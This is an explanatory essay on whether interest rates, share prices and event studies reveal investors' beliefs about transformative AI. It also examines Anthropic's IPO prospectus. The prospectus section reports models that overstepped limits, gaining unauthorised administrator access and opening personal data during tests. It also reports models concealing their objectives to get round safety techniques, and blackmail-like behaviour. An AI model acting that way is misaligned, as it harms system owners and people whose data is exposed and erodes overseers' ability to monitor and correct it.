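In an appendix to the forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give three more reasons to distrust share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear lowers share prices while hope raises them, whereas both raise interest rates. A government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI. The company also might not be publicly listed, although Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 has made this less of a problem. Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers. If ten companies sell equally good AI doctors, patients may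 save thousands of dollars each while none of the ten companies earns much.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher whose views the appendix criticises, replied that chip makers' share prices should be compared with those of other companies instead of being judged in absolute terms. This answers the discount rate problem well, because a higher rate affects all companies. He also argued that the leading chip makers are publicly traded, are hard to displace and profit no matter who wins the race to build AI. But a rise in chip shares can't show whether investors fear extinction, and it may only mean that they expect strong chip sales for a few years.

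### Who gains, and who buys the bonds

The formula treats everyone as one average person, who gets richer when the economy does. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and a worker who expects to lose her job will want to save more, however fast the economy grows. If she expects her own consumption to fall by 1% a year, the formula's growth term is −2 percentage points for her.

Caleb Maresca of New York University has built this idea into a model. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer. The extra return that shares offer over safe bonds widens from 6% to more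 than 20% in Maresca's model.

Chow and colleagues had partly answered this objection in 2023. They argue that wealthy people count for more in financial markets, so even if only a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend early would push rates up. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without nearly everyone benefiting. The first reply works only if the elite actually borrows against its future wealth. A founder whose fortune consists of AI shares might find it hard to borrow much against them, because a bank can't be sure what they will be worth. The second reply assumes growth of 30%, but Maresca's result needs only 11%.

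The way AI's gains are distributed can also push interest rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that a household's share of the new AI workforce would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, and found that the resulting competition for wealth raises rates substantially. According to Blockworks, a financial news site, he describes the two papers as bracketing "the range of theoretical possibilities".

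Rates might fall even if nobody became poorer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, starts from the fact that rich people save a larger share of their income. In the model, if AI shifts income towards owners of capital, total saving increases, some of the extra money goes into safe assets such as government bonds, and interest rates fall over time. Saving rises because people have already become rich, whereas in the five-step argument people save less because they expect to be rich later.

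Some professional investors reason along these lines. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, has suggested that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if it raises long-run growth. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron also question whether falling yields must mean that investors expect less growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, which would make it safer to lend to an indebted government. An investor who believes this could expect large gains from AI and still accept a low rate.

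Money might also stay just as useful as people get richer. If AI companies invented a treatment that added 30 healthy years to a person's life, people would have a strong reason to save for it, however rich they expected to be. Chow and colleagues accept that a steady supply of such new goods could break the link between growth and rates. Envy could also break it, if people cared only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not a single thing. None of this affects the argument about extinction, since nobody would be alive to buy the new goods or compare themselves with their neighbours.

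### Disasters that people survive

The risk of extinction raises interest rates, but the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors can lower them. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a collapse that halves everyone's consumption, and the government would still repay its bonds afterward. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people after the collapse as before it. Bonds then work like insurance, and the extra demand for them lowers the real rate by about 3 points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by only 1 point.

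An investor who saw both dangers as equally likely would therefore accept a lower rate than one who saw neither. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that survivable disasters probably reduce rates, and they limit their claim to extinction. But investors who worry about AI are probably thinking of various outcomes, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and war, and most of these would leave survivors. Rates could therefore be low even if investors were very worried about AI.

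High share prices can also partly reflect fear. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which discusses hedging against such disasters as a reason AI progress might raise share prices. An illustrator who thinks AI will destroy her income might buy shares in AI companies so that she gains something if she loses her job. If many people did this, their buying would push up the price of those shares.

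### Forces that have nothing to do with AI

Real rates fell for decades before the pandemic, as populations aged, productivity grew more slowly and emerging economies sent their savings abroad. Since 2020, many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about a percentage point. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for the cause by adding up how far the rate moved around various kinds of news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, which they think is probably an upper estimate. News about AI and about monetary policy explained none of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.

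If specialists can't explain a one-point rise after it has happened, nobody can confidently attribute 0.5 points of today's rate to a 10% chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that the effect of explosive growth would be large enough to outweigh all other influences on rates. This is convincing for the 16-point effect in the first case but not for the half-point effect in the second.

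A high rate would also be ambiguous, because companies that borrow to build data centres raise interest rates even if their lenders expect nothing more from AI than steady repayments. In a Reuters column, Mike Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and he thinks this spending may be a major reason for higher yields.

### Betting over decades

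Step 5 depends on traders being willing to act on what they know. Chow and colleagues estimate that if rates should be 3 percentage points higher, about $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. By their rough arithmetic, a fund holding inflation-linked bonds with an average life of 20 years would lose 60% of its value if rates rose that much (about 45% with compounding), and anyone who had bet against the fund would profit.

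The paper also gives examples of markets that were surprisingly well informed. In 1954, after the first public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, although the use of lithium in the bombs was secret. But those traders found out quickly whether they were right. The paper lists tests of how well markets forecast over longer periods as future work.

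A bet on 30-year rates can look wrong for years. According to one comment on the forum post, nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes bets that long with the firm's money, and a trader who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Such a bet can also pay off for reasons other than AI. Anyone who bet against long-term bonds at the end of 2022, when the 30-year rate was 1.6%, was probably ahead by March 2026, but Halperin himself doesn't credit AI with most of the rise in rates.

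Another commenter doubted that bond traders have any estimate of the chance of transformative AI. Others replied that the subject is too prominent, and the possible profits too large, for every trader to have ignored it. The interest rate can't show which side is right, because it would be equally low whether traders had studied the case for transformative AI and rejected it or had never thought about it.

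Extinction creates a further difficulty, because a bet on rising rates pays nothing if everyone dies before the market reacts. Chow and colleagues point out that people who expect extinction could still gain by borrowing money and spending it now. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year expects to repay only half of an interest-free loan, whatever other investors think. But most people can't borrow much more than their income supports, so even many convinced households might hardly move interest rates.

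## How bonds and shares have reacted to AI news

The level of interest rates reveals little about investors' views on AI because many other things, such as population aging, also affect it. Changes in rates around AI news are more informative. A population's age barely changes in a week, so if long-term rates regularly move around OpenAI's model releases, AI is a plausible reason. An event study looks for this pattern by comparing prices around certain events with prices at other times.

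Andrews and Farboodi carried out the main event study of AI and bonds. Its July 2026 version tracks US government bond yields from November 2022 to December 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when higher demand raises the price.

### Thirty release dates

The study uses 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major version of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because they most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between pairs of AI answers. They preferred release dates to earnings announcements because a release mostly brings news about the technology rather than a company's finances.

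They also classified each release as good or bad news about the pace of progress, using forecasts on the website Metaculus of when the first general AI system will be announced. If the median forecast moved closer to the present in the 15 trading days before and after a release, they counted the release as good news. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and 13 were bad. "Good" only means that AI seemed to be progressing faster, which someone who fears AI might consider terrible.

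Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also over a shorter window of 15 days on each side. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see a model before the public does. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Many windows overlap, since 16 of the 30 release dates fell in 2025. GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1, so their windows cover nearly the same days. They therefore used a regression that attributes each day's change in yields to all the releases near it.

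### Did yields fall by chance?

Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall came mostly around good-news releases. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the change.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so a change around only 30 dates could be due to luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test, which replaced the real dates with random trading days while keeping the number in each year the same. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produced an equally large change. The test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, which would be wrong if one company rushed to release a model because a rival had just released one.

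Andrews and Farboodi's time-shift test doesn't need that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If the releases affect yields, yields should fall more in the true alignment than in most of the shifted ones. The test needs a long stretch of data after the last release, so they had to leave out every release after July 7, 2025.

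Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no effect. The p-values account for the number of bonds tested, because testing more bonds makes an extreme result more likely to occur by chance.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
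| 17 good-news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The fall in yields after good-news releases is significant on both tests in the shorter window, but only on the permutation test in the longer one. The evidence that yields fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

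Other news could still have caused the fall in yields. GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and frightened investors tend to buy government bonds. Leaving out any single date hardly changed the result, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant. The fall at long maturities remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

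The timing is harder to interpret because yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, when few people had seen the models. Leaks and early access may explain this, or something else may have lowered yields and the releases happened to come afterwards.

### Why the direction is surprising

Bond yields fell, and they fell most when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster. According to the argument in the previous section, faster AI progress should instead raise long-term rates, whether investors expect riches or extinction.

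Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to estimate which changes in investors' beliefs could explain the fall in interest rates. The real rates that bond prices imply for the period starting ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. In the model, this fall could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings) by 0.098 points. It could also mean that they lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, because each point of growth changes the interest rate by two points when γ, people's aversion to uneven consumption, is 2. A mixture of the two would also fit. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to have played little role.

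Over 30 releases, these small changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance. The second total is hard to believe. Unless the probability rose again between releases, investors must have started with at least 2.93% a year, which amounts to a 59% chance within 30 years. That would fit the 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 only if the rate without AI had been about −1.3%. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible. Long-term real rates also rose between 2022 and 2026, so other factors must have more than offset the falls around releases.

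### Explanations that remain possible

Andrews and Farboodi accept that three mechanisms from the previous section could make yields fall on good news about AI. Buyers of safe bonds may expect to lose out from AI, rich people may save much of their gains, or faster growth may make US government debt safer.

They have some evidence against the third explanation. If AI news made US government debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price mostly behaved as it did around random dates. They can't decide between the other two explanations.

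None of the three explains why yields didn't rise around bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not bad news in every respect. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases, compared with 1.3 around the good-news ones. This is weak evidence, because the forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could barely rise after that.

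The paper still concludes that investors take transformative AI seriously. It argues that government bonds have no direct connection to AI companies, so an investor who expects AI only to enrich a few of those companies has little reason to pay more for a 20-year Treasury bond. But investors could also react to AI news because they expect a much smaller change, such as slightly lower inflation. Ordinary long-term Treasuries did rise in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that expected inflation fell. This difference also means that a change in the perceived risk of extinction can't be the only cause, since extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless.

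Andrews and Farboodi (2025) have changed their interpretation since the first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI*. That version, from July 2025, had data only for 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and they thought that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects. They asked in the title of a later draft whether markets believe in transformative AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered "No".

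The evidence doesn't fully support that answer. An MIT Sloan article about an earlier version of the study reports that forecasters had become more optimistic about AI progress around the releases, and that yields fell more at those times. The 2026 version lists lower growth expectations as only one of several possible explanations. Both versions report the same main finding, a fall in yields, so whether that fall looks like disbelief depends largely on the choice of economic model.

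### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the direction of the market reaction depends on whether the model is open or closed. Anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it on their own computers, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and sells access. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample consists of closed flagship models. Björkegren studied 47 models, including 23 open ones from developers such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

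Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, while after an open release they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. When Björkegren combined the two groups, he found no clear effect. The difference between the groups is statistically strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain, and in some of his checks he couldn't distinguish it from the general trend.

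This difference is hard to explain by AI progress alone, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models tend to be weaker, and many come from China, but neither fact accounted for the difference. Changes in Metaculus forecasts didn't account for it either, although Andrews and Farboodi found that they mattered. The two studies used different samples, and when Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to theirs, yields still fell around good-news releases, but less clearly.

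Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI or who will have to borrow. A hospital group that downloads an open model may borrow to buy computers to run it, while one that uses a closed model pays a monthly bill. Enough borrowing of this kind would raise interest rates, whatever investors thought about growth or extinction.

### What AI spending implies about growth

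Technology companies reveal something about their expectations when they decide how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculated how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that is just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion.
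2. Actual and projected investment for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion.
3. After the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, this is enough to make the stock about 2.7 times as large and keep it there.
4. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if they believe the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

That belief alone implies that AI will add about 5% to US economic output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of two years. The gain would be about 20% after one more jump and 58% after two. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not estimate it from investment data.

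Even the 5% may be too high. The paper acknowledges that the companies may be caught up in a bubble, or that each may be building for customers that only one of them can win. The model also assumes that output in the rest of the economy stays constant. If AI companies take business from accountants and publishers, total output will grow by less than the AI sector does.

Their results also show that high hopes for AI need not push interest rates up much. Expected long-run growth in the model is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps and people keep saving in case the next one doesn't arrive. The researchers think this simplified calculation understates the effect on rates. They derive the 7% from share prices, and much of it comes from their assumption that shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage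 points more than inflation-linked bonds pay.

### DeepSeek and the price of chips

DeepSeek released its open model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, investors sold shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the company lost a record $589 billion in market value, according to a Yahoo Finance report that Björkegren cites.

R1 was a step forward for AI, yet it hurt Nvidia, the company that had gained most from the boom. The report linked the fall in Nvidia's shares to doubts about AI spending. If developers can build good AI with fewer chips, Nvidia may sell fewer of them or have to accept lower prices. Investors could have sold for that reason whether they thought freely available AI would cure diseases or help terrorists. The fall is therefore evidence about expected competition and demand for chips, but not about the harm investors expected from AI.

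Such large reactions are unusual. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates.

### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, the same month METR reported faster progress inside Anthropic and the AI Futures Project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. Nvidia's share price fell by nearly half from its October 6 record, and the S&P 500 briefly fell more than 11% below its high, according to HeadTopics' compilation of agency reports, *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*.

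The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) gives three causes for the fall in AI shares: a leadership crisis at Nvidia, the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, and circular financing. In circular financing, a chip maker might invest in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. An investor can doubt this and still expect rapid AI progress, if they think customers will get most of the gains.

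By December 1 the shares had partly recovered:

| Measure | December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 34% below its October record |
| S&P 500 | 5.3% below its high, but up about 8% in 2026 |
| S&P 500 price relative to expected yearly earnings | About 17 times, the lowest since 2023 |
| Anthropic | $110.76, compared with $83 when it first sold shares in November |

The technology rally paused the next day, according to dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

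The ten-year Treasury yield was also high, closing at 5.05% on December 1, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). Job openings and manufacturing had beaten expectations, and traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). This is a simpler explanation for the high yield than transformative AI, which should also raise interest rates.

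### Why share prices don't measure harm to society

On December 1, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical way to solve the mathematical problems behind some of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Nobody can yet use the method in practice. HeadTopics reports that Anthropic's shares first fell by more than 4% and then ended the day 4% higher. The shares may have fallen because investors feared lawsuits or regulation, and recovered because investors saw the discovery as proof of a valuable product. Even an investor who expected criminals to empty other people's bank accounts would have had reason to sell only if Anthropic was likely to bear some of the losses.

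Job losses can raise share prices. If a bank replaces 1,000 clerks with AI, it saves their wages, and both the bank and its AI supplier may become more valuable. The clerks' lost income lowers share prices only if it leads to lower sales, higher taxes or a political backlash.

Fear of extinction should lower share prices, but the effect would be hard to detect. An investor who came to see a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would have reason to value shares about 10% less at most, since shares would still pay dividends until then. The reduction would apply to a supermarket chain as much as to Nvidia, so comparing AI shares with other shares wouldn't reveal it. A 10% drop in the whole market could also have many other causes, as November's slightly larger fall did.

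## What investors are told about harm to society, and why they may discount it

Share prices and most of the warnings that companies write for investors leave out most of the harm that a company doesn't pay for. A company that sells shares to the US public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Its risk factors section lists what could harm an investment in the company. A danger that the company's staff know about affects the share price by this route only if they put it in the filing, investors read and believe it, and it changes what investors will pay.

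### Which harms have to go in

SEC rules require companies to disclose the "material" factors that make an investment risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important in deciding whether to buy. The rules protect people who buy shares, so harm to anyone else counts only if it could also hurt the company. A factory owner whose smoke makes the neighbours ill has to mention it if the neighbours might sue or a regulator might close the factory, but can probably leave it out if it could never cost the company anything.

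By the same logic, an AI company does not have to warn investors that its product could put millions of bookkeepers out of work, unless angry voters might then get the product taxed or banned.

Fear of lawsuits makes the list of risks longer. Buyers who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the prospectus omitted something material. They have much less reason to sue over an exaggerated danger, so lawyers tend to include almost anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The SEC has tried to discourage padding by requiring a short summary if the risk factors exceed 15 pages.

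### What Anthropic put in its prospectus

Anthropic's staff had spoken openly about extinction before the company filed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI do what people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. (S-1 is the SEC's name for the form that contains the prospectus.)

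Anthropic made the filing public on October 26. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people fear that quantum computers will cause human extinction, so the length of the risk factors is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's product is.

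Anthropic's gravest warning is that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them, or give them a high degree of autonomy. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

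The company also explained why such problems may become harder to catch. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". A flaw in one model could also carry over into the models it helps build and be hard to detect there.

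Anthropic had to connect each danger to its business, because that is what the rules ask for:

| Danger to people outside the company | Cost to investors that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| AI improves faster than safety measures | Regulators intervene and the company's reputation suffers |
| Any company's AI causes a serious accident | A public backlash and sweeping regulation hurt the whole industry |
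| Models manipulate people | Lawsuits and scrutiny follow, even if the manipulation is only perceived |
| Criminals get past the safeguards | Damage from misuse harms the company |
| Data centres use up land, water and power | Regulators impose new requirements or charges |

The most informative item may be Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can infer from this that the company might have to pay for a disaster itself. The warning also implies that victims might never be fully compensated, though Anthropic had no duty to say so.

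One lawsuit has already made AI's potential harm to society an ordinary business risk for developers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

A company's caution can also put investors' returns at risk. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and drive customers away. It is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a social purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could make some investors value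 the shares less.

### Did the wording soften the danger?

Zvi thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and what the company would give up for safety. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine matter. He thinks this is because the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

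Anthropic's IPO filing said that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk had been raised "both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. An investor who read only that sentence wouldn't learn that one of the worried people inside the company is its chief executive, or that he has put the chance of disaster as high as one in four.

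The criticism that the warning is brief is weaker. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic makes much the same point about risks to "society" in a second passage, and the warnings about blackmail, break-ins and insurance are unusual for a company to write. But at the end of the second passage, Anthropic promises to work on reducing the risks and then adds a stock phrase, "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". It uses nearly the same wording about achieving its corporate purpose. Investors see such phrases in every prospectus, applied to new products and drug trials, and may have stopped noticing them.

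Zvi also inferred from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Events in November are some evidence against this. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems were safe, and at the end of the month he announced that Anthropic would start training its next top model at least six weeks late. The delay is short, but it is a disadvantage for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

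The filing was also long enough to confuse careful readers. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. IBTimes UK reported that the concern was about future systems and that Anthropic did not claim Claude behaves this way now. These accounts appear to contradict each other, although both journalists had read the filing to write about it.

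### The largest share sale in history

Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. On November 18 it set the price at $83, even though many investors feared an AI bubble (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). The company sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, and the total rose to 1.127 billion shares after the banks used their option to buy more (Anthropic, 2026).

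Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50. They closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered. Around half of the institutional accounts that applied got nothing, and individual investors received 15% of the shares, less than expected, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

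Buyers may not have believed the warning, but professional investors are unlikely to have overlooked it. Anthropic had circulated a draft among them in September, and 80 of its 261 pages covered risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The public version led to headlines around the world about human extinction. Some individual investors may have missed those headlines, but individuals bought only a small part of the offering.

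Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order also have a reason to ask for more shares than they want, so demand for six times the supply doesn't mean that they wanted to own that many shares.

The price soon fell as well. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the shares dropped below $83 on November 24. They sank as low as $73.85 and were back at about $106 by November 30, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). The risk of extinction can't have risen and fallen that much within two weeks, so the swings must have come mostly from something else. Neither the buying on the first day nor the selling on the fourth therefore shows whether investors believed the warning.

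Brokers gave commercial reasons for buying Anthropic's stock. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* summarises three. Oppenheimer expected $275 billion in revenue and healthy profit margins in 2028, and Wedbush pointed to Anthropic's lead in AI models for businesses. Canaccord argued that as AI moves from helping employees to completing the work itself, Anthropic can compete for the money that companies now spend on labour. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Canaccord in effect treated that prospect as a reason to buy.

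### Why extinction drops out of the choice

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody prospectus written before the real one came out, called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". But an investor choosing between two holdings doesn't need to price that risk, because it would wipe out both.

Suppose that $100 in AI shares would grow to $200 over ten years if humanity survives, and that $100 in government bonds would grow to $130. If the chance of extinction is p, the expected payoffs are

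(1 − p) × $200 and (1 − p) × $130.

The expected payoff is $200 for the shares and $130 for the bonds when p = 0, $160 and $104 when p = 20%, and $100 and $65 when p = 50%. The shares always pay about 1.54 times as much as the bonds because both payoffs are multiplied by (1 − p). Zvi makes the same point about Anthropic's own securities when he writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor who fully agreed with the warning could therefore still prefer the shares. The belief might lead her to save less overall, which is how extinction risk affects interest rates, but it gives her no reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else.

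This argument works only for extinction. After a disaster that leaves survivors, some assets are worth more than others, so a person who expects one might want farmland or cash instead of AI shares. The argument also assumes that buying shares doesn't change p. One investor's purchase of a few thousand shares hardly changes how dangerous AI becomes, but the $81 billion that all the buyers provided together might change it, because Anthropic can spend the money on computing power. Each buyer can still correctly think that the company would have raised the money without her.

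### Who pays for a smaller catastrophe

Disasters short of extinction should affect the share price, but only up to a point, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an Anthropic model causes an accident next year that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. Even if courts held Anthropic responsible for all of it, shareholders would lose at most the whole company, which was worth $1.27 trillion at the first day's close. A 1% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $12.7 billion, so the share price would reflect about a quarter of the expected damage. The rest would fall on the victims, on governments that help them, and on insurers to the extent they had agreed to cover it.

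Investors would account for even less of the harm if nobody could prove which company's model caused it. They might account for more if a smaller accident led governments to shut down the industry, since shareholders could then lose everything over damage far below the value of the company.

Investors who plan to sell soon also have little use for a warning about the next decade. A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 1% a year, or a quarter of a percent in the three months between a fund's reports to its clients. Anthropic's shares rose by about 16% on November 30. Many of its investors were watching December 15, when some earlier shareholders could start to sell. The National reports that PitchBook, which researches private companies, expected 2027 to be the weakest year for the shares because of such sales.

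Professional managers face a further problem, because clients compare them with their rivals. Suppose a manager sells her AI shares out of fear, and over the next year her fund gains 8% while similar funds gain 20%. Some clients will leave, and she may lose her job. If a crash comes instead, she will look wise, but her rivals will probably keep their jobs too, since they all lost money together. If everyone dies, selling the shares won't have helped her. She may take the danger seriously in private and still keep the shares to protect her job.

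### When warnings become routine

The previous explanations assume that investors take in the warning, but research on ordinary company reports suggests that they are often slow to do so. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared the wording of US companies' regular reports with that of their earlier ones. Share prices hardly moved when a company changed its wording, but companies that had made large changes did worse over the following months, and changes in the risk factors were especially informative. Investors apparently learned the bad news only when it showed up elsewhere. The finding may not apply to a famous prospectus that journalists searched for its most alarming sentences.

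Investors may also have read Anthropic's warning and doubted that the company meant it. The State of AI argues that Anthropic has given up little by talking about existential risk, and that such talk has helped set it apart from competitors. Boston 25 News similarly describes the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways the company's main selling point. The threat of lawsuits doesn't fully answer this suspicion, because lawsuits mainly punish companies for leaving dangers out. A sceptic can therefore regard the extinction passage as advertising that also gives the company legal protection.

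Analysts who worry about dangerous models tend to describe the risk in business terms, as Anthropic did. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said in September that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) had scored Anthropic on matters such as its dependence on suppliers and its governance. David Hsu of the Wharton School was an exception. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up, and that this was not an ordinary technology risk.

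### Investors who own a bit of everything

Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have a reason to care about damage that Anthropic's other shareholders can ignore. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A fund like this can't avoid harm to the economy by choosing better companies, because it already owns shares in most of them.

Suppose a fund holds 1% of every listed company, and an AI company releases a powerful model without adequate safeguards. The release adds $200 billion to the AI company's value, but criminals use the model to attack banks and hospitals, which takes $500 billion off the value of other companies. An investor who owns 1% of the AI company and nothing else gains $2 billion, but the fund loses $3 billion overall, so it should want the company to wait.

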